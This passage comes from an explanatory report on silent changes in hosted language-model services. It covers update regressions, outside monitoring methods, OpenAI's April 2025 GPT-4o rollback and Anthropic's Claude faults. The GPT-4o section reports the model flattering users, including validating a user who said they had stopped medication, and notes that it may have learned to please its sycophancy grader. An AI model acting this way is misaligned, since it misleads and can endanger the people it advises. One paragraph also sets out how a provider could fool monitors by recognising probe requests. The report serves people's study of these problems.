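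An earlier update raised accuracy on the comments by an average of 11.8 points but lowered it on the GitHub discussions by 16.8. Ma and colleagues suspect that a new training method was the cause. The pattern would also fit a shift in the model's usual answer, as with the primes. Only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, against 74 of the 174 discussions, so a model that became more likely to answer "non-toxic" would gain accuracy on the comments and lose it on the discussions. A program that always answered "non-toxic" would have scored 95.9 percent on the comments, higher than any of the 20 combinations of model and prompt. A re-test therefore needs roughly the same mix of cases that the system will meet in use, because otherwise a shift in its usual answer can be mistaken for a change in skill.

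Across all the updates, 10.9 percent of individual answers were negative flips, meaning they had been correct before the update and were wrong after it. Even updates that improved overall accuracy nearly always caused at least one. Checking the model's consistency was little help in spotting the flips, because in 63.8 percent of them it gave the same answer on all 20 repeated runs.

Researchers have since looked for better warning signs of regression. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) covers six updates and six benchmarks. The new model's confidence predicted regression best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two versions' probabilities worked better on harder mathematics and code, but no signal worked everywhere. The prompt also affects regression. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based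 Relevance Assessments* (2026), models judged whether documents answered search queries, and a prompt with a detailed marking scheme produced far more negative flips than a simpler one in nearly every model family.

Even a developer who pins a version eventually has to move to a new model. According to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), providers have been retiring models roughly every 12 months, and the old prompt can't simply be reused, because it may make a good new model look bad. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio took a couple of months to make its first move to a new model. With a fixed set of tests and a routine for repairing the prompts that failed them, the time fell to a couple of weeks.

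Developers who miss a model's retirement date can be left with a program that seems to run normally but has failed. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examines how developers of open-source applications handled model retirements. Of 180 genuine migrations, 14 involved a silent failure. In one, the error-handling code turned the retired model's error message into a constant answer, so a program for identifying dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time.

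### Watching a service from outside

Developers can look up when a model will be retired, but they can't look up silent updates. The obvious way to detect one is to give the service the same test repeatedly, and the main problem is cost. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day. Its maker stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, the maker of a tracker for Anthropic's coding tool put the list price of running 50 programming tasks a day at $100 to $150 and conceded that the daily results were too noisy to be very useful. With 50 tasks, a score of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

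Tests of this kind still run. In November 2026, the tracker described in AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* was running its coding tests every four hours and shorter probes every hour.

A cheaper approach is to test for any difference in a service's answers without judging their quality. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a service, and as many from a reference, which can be a trusted copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date. They compare answers to the same prompt character by character. If answers from different sources match less often than answers from the same source, the sources probably differ. A simulation shows how large a gap could arise by chance. In trials on models they had deliberately altered, the test detected the typical alteration 77.4 percent of the time.

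In the summer of 2024 they applied it to Llama, a family of models from Meta that are open-weight, meaning that Meta publishes the weights and any company can run them. They tested 31 endpoints. Each endpoint is the address to which software sends requests for one model at one provider. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as a different model would have. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed a modification that could alter the answers.

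The differences between hosts have persisted. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reported surprisingly uneven mathematics scores for the same OpenAI open-weight model hosted by different companies. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to unofficial resellers and found that several supposed copies of well-known models gave statistically different answers from the official ones. According to the paper, passing the test does not prove that a reseller is serving the real model, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

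### Tracking log probabilities

An audit by Gao and colleagues cost less than a dollar, which is cheap for one check but expensive for a check every hour. The method of Chauvin and colleagues, called log probability tracking, costs about a thousandth as much. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before it picks a token it computes a probability for every token it knows, and some providers will return the logarithms of the highest of these. A single reply then contains several precise numbers as well as a word. The method works as follows:

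1. Send the service the single letter "x" and request one token in reply, with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens (5 to 20 of them, depending on the provider).
2. Repeat the request, for example every hour for a day, and average each token's log probability. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher.
3. Do the same over a second period. For each token, take the difference between the two averages, ignoring its sign, then average these differences over all the tokens to get a score.
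4. Pool the replies from both periods, split them at random into two equal groups and compute the score again. Do this many times. The share of random splits that score at least as high as the real one is the p-value, and a small p-value is evidence of a change.

Suppose there are only two tokens, with average log probabilities of −0.5 and −2.0 on Monday and −0.8 and −1.9 on Tuesday. The differences are 0.3 and 0.1, so the score is 0.2. If only 2 of 1,000 random splits reach 0.2, chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the two days.

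The averaging is necessary because rounding differences make the numbers vary even when nobody has changed the model. The random splits, known as a permutation test, show how much difference this variation alone can produce, because if nothing has changed, it shouldn't matter which day a reply came from.

The letter "x" can reveal a change in, say, tax advice because most modifications alter all or nearly all of a model's weights, which slightly shifts the next-token probabilities after any prompt, even an irrelevant one. Chauvin and colleagues tried longer prompts and found them only about one percentage point better.

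To compare methods, they made 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models, some changed by a single step of fine-tuning. They measured how often each method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, where guessing would score 50 percent. Log probability tracking scored 91.5 percent, a set of 100 algebra questions 87.8 percent, and Model Equality Testing 67.0 percent. The gap between the first two is within the margin of error, so the stronger argument for log probability tracking is its price. At GPT-4.1 rates, a year of hourly requests costs $0.14, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for Model Equality Testing. At one request an hour, it takes about a day to collect enough replies for a good comparison.

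### How often services change without notice

Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 commercial endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months. They scored the difference between each day's replies and the previous day's, and counted a change only if the score rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This strict rule keeps false alarms rare but may miss small changes. They found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years of monitoring, or about one per endpoint every 14 months.

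The changes were very unevenly spread. Of the 37, 34 affected open-weight models. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, and xAI's 14 had one in 2.8. The other eight providers, which mostly host other companies' models, had 36 changes in 33.1 endpoint-years, or slightly more than one per endpoint per year. One of these was to OpenAI's GPT-4o, hosted on Microsoft's Azure.

The best evidence suggests that OpenAI does not constantly tamper with the pinned versions it hosts, although it is commonly believed that providers do. The operators of AI Stupid Level, for example, write that AI models "change without changing their name." That is true of general names, and fairly often of open-weight models at outside hosts. The evidence on OpenAI's pinned versions has limits, because zero changes in 6.9 endpoint-years is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 a year,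 and the strict rule could have hidden small changes.

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, also tested one of the same pinned versions, a GPT-4o release dated August 2024. They gave it a single physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025, 6,930 times in all. The average score was 0.63 out of 1, with no significant trend up or down, but scores rose and fell in daily and weekly cycles. These cycles accounted for about 20 percent of the variation over time and moved the score by up to 0.14. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may use faster but cruder methods when their servers are busy. This is plausible but unproven, and results from one physics problem may not hold for other tasks.

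Log probability tracking showed no change in that version over the same months. The two results are compatible because the tracking compared each full day with the next, which would cancel out a daily rhythm. Someone who re-tests a pinned version should probably do it at the same hours and on the same days of the week as the original test, or spread both tests over a week. Otherwise, they might mistake a temporary drop in performance at a busy time for the effect of a bad update.

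The stability of a model's behaviour also depends heavily on who hosts it. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, followed the open-weight model Kimi K2 at several companies in November 2025, using 800 short requests for each check. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's maker, was completely stable, while nearly every check at DeepInfra signalled a change. An endpoint like DeepInfra's may be unstable all the time, perhaps because the host spreads requests over different kinds of machine. If so, it has no settled behaviour for a track record to describe.

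These rates help estimate r, the yearly rate of harmful changes used in the formula for spacing checks. For an open-weight model at an outside host, one detectable change a year is a reasonable starting point, and r should be lower because many changes do no harm. r would also have to cover changes outside the model, such as new tax rules, which need a separate estimate because monitoring the model can't detect them.

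### Near-ties between two words

Many endpoints don't support log probability tracking. Of those that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23 percent returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that uses only the words the model returns. It relies on prompts, called border inputs, for which two words are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice.

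A near-tie between two tokens makes small changes to a model easy to detect because of how models pick words. A model gives each token a score, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the highest. If only two tokens are in contention and their scores differ by g, the leader appears with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)) at temperature T. At T = 0.01, two perfectly tied tokens each appear half the time. If a tiny change to the model moves their scores 0.05 apart, the leader appears 99.3 percent of the time, and a handful of replies is enough to detect the change. If the scores had started 1.0 apart, the same change might reduce the gap to 0.95, and the leader would still appear practically every time.

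Chauvin and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. For two tokens, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of one reply is p(1 − p)d²/T², where p is the probability of the more likely token and d is a small change in the gap between the two. In a tie, p(1 − p) is a quarter, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T², so the ratio falls to zero. At a low temperature, border inputs are therefore extremely good for detecting small changes, while ordinary prompts are almost useless.

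Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but near-ties are common enough in practice because computers round numbers and server conditions vary. To find them, B3IT sends very short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. About three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one such prompt. B3IT then samples each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference. A later check takes three replies to each of five prompts and compares how often each word appears with the reference. If a prompt that used to produce two words now produces only one, something has probably changed.

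On the altered test models, B3IT was nearly as accurate as log probability tracking, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best other method that used only the output text cost $67 a year to come close to that accuracy. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year per endpoint on the cheaper endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored in the field.

They checked 53 of these endpoints daily for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. That is about 2.4 per endpoint-year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, but the two figures aren't really comparable because the endpoints were all cheap ones, 23 days is short, and some of the changes may have had a common cause. Together AI disclosed one of the eight in its public changelog for 29 January, which records that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. A developer who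 read the changelog would have known, but her program would still have requested the old model by name and received answers from the new one.

### Evasion, and the difference between changed and worse

Providers have mostly been unwilling to explain what outside monitors find. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about suspected changes in mid-2025, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Parasail, however, confirmed to Leshin and colleagues that a machine failure had forced it to switch to another hardware supplier on the occasion they had flagged.

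A provider could fairly easily hide its changes from a monitor. It could recognise the monitor's requests, which are easy to spot if they are just the letter "x" sent every hour, and send them to an unchanged copy of the model. It could also store old replies and return them. Chauvin and colleagues think that both tricks risk exposure through inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. This seems right for a large company, but perhaps less so for an obscure reseller.

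Providers can also block monitoring without meaning to. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter. This made one-token checks impossible there, though they still worked on OpenAI's own service. B3IT failed on two endpoints at Amazon because Amazon hid the model's reasoning, which included the first token.

Some changes do not affect the first token of an answer. For example, a provider could shorten answers at busy times by adjusting how readily the model stops. All these monitors also cover only the endpoints that developers use, so they would not detect a change to the harness of a chat app.

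A correct alarm shows that a service has changed, but not whether it got worse. Gao and colleagues found that the size of the difference between two endpoints explained only about 39 percent of the variation in the difference between their scores on programming problems. Some endpoints differed greatly because they were wrong in different ways. One change detected by log probability tracking seems to have affected only how the provider turned tokens into text. These methods also cannot always distinguish faults in serving a model, like Anthropic's in 2025, from deliberate improvements. An alarm is therefore a reason to run a proper test on the user's own questions, as the second stage of checking.

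Any of these methods would surely have detected a difference between the March and June versions of GPT-4, but whether the change was an improvement depended on the user. For a programmer who copied code out of the chat window by hand, the June version was better, with 70 percent of its solutions correct instead of 52 percent. But a company whose software ran the same answers unedited would have seen its success rate fall to 10 percent.

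## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and then called it a mistake, whereas in the 2023 dispute over GPT-4 people disagreed about whether the model had got worse at all.

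### Five days in April

OpenAI's fullest account of the update is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the model's flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

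OpenAI had expected the change to be fairly subtle, so it made no effort to announce it. In a short entry in its *Model Release Notes* for 25 April, the company mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds". Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", though according to The Decoder he also admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for heavy flattery. Users could not have learned from the release note that ChatGPT had become more likely to praise a bad plan.

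Users complained at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more worrying examples. When one user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user asked when people would get a real account of day-to-day changes in the model and complained that a Twitter post was not enough.

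The café reply was a clear mistake in Raz's sense, because the user already knew the idea was bad. Someone who sincerely asked about her own plan would have taken the same reply as good news.

Restoring the earlier version did not fully solve the problem either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, and that Altman described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version because it didn't want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In March, Altman and other company leaders had already received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person had. A test that compared the April version only with its predecessor would therefore have missed any flattery the two had in common. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and a fault can build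 up over several updates without any one of them looking alarming.

### How the flattery got in

Each of these updates involved another round of fine-tuning, which OpenAI calls post-training. Part of it is reinforcement learning, in which, roughly, the model writes several responses to a prompt and OpenAI scores them using reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. OpenAI then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The result depends on how much weight OpenAI gives each signal.

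The April update added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 0.6, while their scores from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20 percent of the total weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each moved 20 percent of the weight to user ratings would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would put the flattering answer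 ahead. OpenAI has not published its weights, and its changes were of different kinds, but the example shows why testing the parts of an update one at a time isn't enough.

### Why the checks didn't stop it

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before the launch. One was offline evaluations, which test a model on stored questions. These covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for the model's behaviour prohibited it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

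OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. They also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The tests for malicious use would largely miss a model that encourages a well-meaning person's bad decision. OpenAI measured some other kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, but mainly to track overall progress.

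The experts who tried out the model, in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks", came closest to catching the problem. In OpenAI's account, some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to validate users and had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, OpenAI launched the update anyway.

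OpenAI released the update because of its A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. These users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back daily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) wrote that the company's biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule its expert testers.

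The A/B result was weaker evidence than it seemed, because such tests count thumbs up and thumbs down, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on those ratings. The model would probably have scored well whether or not its advice had improved. Adding more users would only have measured the same thing more precisely. A longer test might have helped if people tire of flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the affair, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But long-term satisfaction is also a doubtful measure if people keep returning to an adviser because it flatters them.

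### How people rate a flattering adviser

Raz's test is whether an adviser serves the reasons a person already has. Someone who has wronged a friend has a reason to apologise, even if she does not want to hear it.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes one experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. Compared with those who got a non-sycophantic model, those who got a sycophantic one rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

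Nobody can be sure who was right in those real conflicts, so some of the reassurance may have been deserved. In a companion experiment with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues used written scenarios in which online readers had agreed the person was in the wrong. The effects on judgement were larger, at 62 and 28 percent, and participants again rated the sycophantic responses higher.

People who choose a sycophantic AI may partly know that they aren't choosing it for its advice. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic AI received 54.6 percent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than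 others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Asking users which AI was most useful may therefore mislead less than asking which they preferred, though the quality ratings collected by Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difference is small.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared ratings with measured accuracy. They tested one model, GPT-5.4-mini, with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and with no special instructions. They asked it factual questions and had a simulated user repeatedly push for a wrong answer. The model was accurate 81.9 percent of the time when told to be objective, 59.6 percent with no special instructions and 8.7 percent when told to be strongly sycophantic.

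About 400 people then each used one of the four versions, either to discuss policy questions such as a four-day working week or to get comments on emails they had written. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the uninstructed one. Their ratings of the uninstructed and sycophantic versions did not differ significantly. A company relying on such ratings could have replaced the uninstructed version with the strongly sycophantic one without noticing a problem, and would have had a reason to reject the objective version.

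Each study had only about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could have missed smaller differences. The participants also weren't answering the factual questions on which the versions differed so much. People produced emails of similar quality whichever version they used, so flattery seems to do less damage in some tasks than in others. Even so, the ratings were no guide to which version would stick to a correct answer under pressure.

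### Testing for flattery directly

A better check tests for flattery rather than user satisfaction. In one published test, which Naveed and Fain used, the model gets two accounts of the same quarrel, one from each side. If it tells both narrators that they did nothing wrong, it is probably flattering at least one of them. In another, the tester asks for feedback on the same piece of writing and varies only whether the user claims to have written it. The tester doesn't need to know who was right in the quarrel or how good the writing is.

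The electrician could run a small version of this in a few minutes. She could describe an invoice dispute from her own side, then describe it in a fresh conversation as though she were the customer. Switching off the assistant's memory first would be sensible, because it may otherwise reveal which side she is on. OpenAI has also found that memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases.

However, a short test can miss sycophancy that appears later in a conversation. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models on 390 conversations designed to invite sycophancy. It reports failure rates of 27.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 64.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 94 percent of the failures came after the model's first reply. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy over time, but it compared models only on their replies to opening messages, so it could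 have missed a change in how they respond to a user who persists.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that many models had higher sycophancy scores on personal conflicts than on conflicts at work. A model's good record on workplace questions is therefore weak grounds for relying on its advice about a marriage.

A test also needs cases in which the user is right. When *FIGS* instructed the models to put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell to 3.1 percent on the sycophancy conversations but rose from 0.9 to 15.5 percent on 110 others in which some validation was appropriate. A test made up entirely of bad plans would have missed that increase. It would have the same flaw as the all-prime test of GPT-4, because a model that criticised everything would get full marks.

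### OpenAI's promises and its later record

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including those of personality, reliability and deception, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to expert testers and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to tell users about even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

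There is some evidence that OpenAI's checks improved. In June 2025 it withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for GPT-4o's successor, included results for sycophancy. On a fixed set of messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophancy in a random sample of responses was 69 percent lower for free users and 75 percent lower for paying users. This was an improvement on April, when the A/B tests had no good measure of sycophancy. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so if the same grader marked the tests, part of the gain may come from the model learning to score well with that grader.

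Later reports are less informative on this point. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August 2026 report on ChatGPT's new default models, has sections on mental health and emotional reliance but none on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy, but readers can't compare the new models with the old on it. The report describes another disagreement between tests. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of responses that complied with OpenAI's policies fell from 96.7 percent for the previous default model to 90.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI launched the model because online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. Those experiments are better evidence than users' approval because they concern the harm itself. But self-harm conversations are presumably rare, so a small online experiment could easily miss an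 increase.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that a model now has to pass before even the company's own employees can use it. OpenAI introduced this evaluation mainly because of the model's hacking abilities, so it doesn't show that flattery would stop a launch.

The promise of notice has had mixed results. OpenAI now publishes entries for small changes, such as one in March 2026 that reduced teaser-style phrases like "You'll never believe…". But its 2026 entries on changes of tone describe improvements and list no known weaknesses in the new answers. On 10 January 2026, it reduced GPT-5.2 Thinking's thinking time at two settings because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also accidentally reduced the time at the Extended setting, which people choose when they want more careful answers. The release notes have no entry for that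 day and record both changes under 4 February, when OpenAI corrected the mistake. For 25 days, people who had chosen Extended for difficult questions were relying on a stale track record, with no entry in the release notes to prompt them to check it.

### Starting again with GPT-5

On 7 August 2025, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default. Many users had months of experience with GPT-4o but none with GPT-5. Some told OpenAI that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

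In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,506 popular posts from a Reddit forum about relationships with AI companions, which had more than 27,000 members. Coping with model updates and loss was one of six main themes. The forum's members are not typical users, but their posts show how much some people had come to depend on the way one version of a model responded to them.

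User satisfaction was a misleading measure of the quality of advice in both April and August. Users in the A/B tests liked the April version, which OpenAI withdrew for flattery, and some users disliked GPT-5, which was measurably less sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But if a person mainly wants company from the system and it no longer feels like good company, her dissatisfaction is direct evidence that it has become worse for her purpose.

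OpenAI was under commercial pressure to make ChatGPT warmer. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. In November, according to 9to5Mac, OpenAI promised warmer answers with GPT-5.1. Warm answers need not be sycophantic, but a company that measures success by return visits will find it hard to tell the difference.

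OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. That gave users 15 days to find out whether another model could do what they had relied on GPT-4o for. It later gave users of o3, another old model, 90 days. Longer notice lets users put the same questions to both models while both are available. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March, it automatically continued existing conversations on newer models, so a user could have months of good answers in a conversation and get the next one from a different model.

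## Claude's quality faults in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 and again in March 2026, people using Anthropic's model Claude got worse answers, although Anthropic said nobody had set out to change the model. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, by contrast, was deliberate, though OpenAI didn't intend to make the model flatter users. The 2025 faults in Claude were in the machines that run it. The 2026 faults were in the harness of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for reading, editing and running a programmer's files. Pinning a model version doesn't protect users against either kind of fault.

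### Serving faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults. One of them began on 5 August, when Anthropic mistakenly sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, its mid-sized model, to servers set up for a coming version that could take in a million tokens at once. These servers gave worse answers to ordinary requests. At first, the fault affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers unintentionally sent many more requests the wrong way. The share peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

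The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, the user's follow-ups would probably go there too. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people each send 20 requests, and 5 percent of all requests go to a wrong server and get bad answers. If each request were routed independently, about 640 people would get at least one bad answer, and hardly anyone would get more than a few. With perfectly sticky routing, 50 people would get only bad answers and the other 950 would get none. Average quality is the same in both cases, but with sticky routing a few users would report that Claude had become useless while everyone else saw no change.

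On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to a token that didn't belong in the answer. Users might see a Thai word in the middle of an English reply, or an obvious syntax error in code. The larger Opus 4 and 4.1 models produced such errors for 56.5 hours, according to *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), and Sonnet 4 produced them until 2 September.

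The remaining fault involved a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. Claude computes token probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler ran some steps at 32 bits because that was faster. The mismatch meant that different steps could identify different tokens as the most likely, and sometimes the most likely token was dropped. Anthropic had noticed this in December 2024 and put in a workaround. On 26 August 2025 it deployed what it believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault, in which a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones. This depended on how many requests the chips were processing together and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5, a small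 model, and thought it might have affected Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

Anthropic's usual checks were benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A programmer watching Claude work will notice the mistake, but a benchmark that marks only the finished code doesn't record it. The decline was also harder to detect because it affected only a small share of requests. If 0.8 percent of a benchmark's questions went to the wrong servers and Claude failed every one, the score would fall by less than a point, too little to detect without many thousands of questions. Anthropic later promised to run its quality evaluations continuously on the systems that customers use, so presumably it hadn't been doing so.

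Engineers couldn't freely read the bad conversations either, because Anthropic's privacy rules restrict their access, especially to conversations that users haven't sent in as feedback.

### Changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces a second run of complaints to three changes in the harness. Each got past review in a different way.

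On 4 March, Anthropic knowingly accepted a slight loss of capability in Claude Code to make it faster. Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The default had been high, and some users found that Claude thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default and explained the change in a dialog box. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on medium. On 7 April, the company restored the high default and called the change the wrong tradeoff.

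A user's own small test would probably have missed this. In *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, Saxton (2026) tested a mid-tier model on a program with eight planted faults and on a set of ten mathematics problems, running each task three times at each of three effort levels. All 18 runs got full marks and differed only in how long they took. Even at low effort, the model could do every task that was small enough for Saxton to mark exactly.

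On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to make old Claude Code sessions cheaper to resume. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made earlier edits. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the older reasoning once. A bug made it delete older reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

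This bug got through code review by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle, and an unrelated change to the way Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026) reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 of them open at the time, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in those than in new ones.

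The bug also made customers reach their usage limits faster, because Claude Code could no longer reuse text it had already processed. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic happened to announce on the day of the release that customers would reach their limits sooner at peak hours. Customers whose sessions ran out early could have blamed the announced change.

The last change, on 16 April, was one line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7, released that day, tended to be wordy, so Anthropic told it to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final reply unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. Its pre-launch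 tests had been too narrow, much as OpenAI's had left out flattery a year earlier.

### What users measured, and how Anthropic replied

The most detailed complaint came on 2 April, before any of this was public, when Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, reported on GitHub that Claude Code could no longer do complex engineering. The analysis, also published in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), covers logs from 6,852 sessions between 30 January and 1 April. Claude read files 6.6 times for every edit until 12 February, but only 2.0 times between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2 percent to 33.7 percent, and the user interrupted it more than six times as often per tool call.

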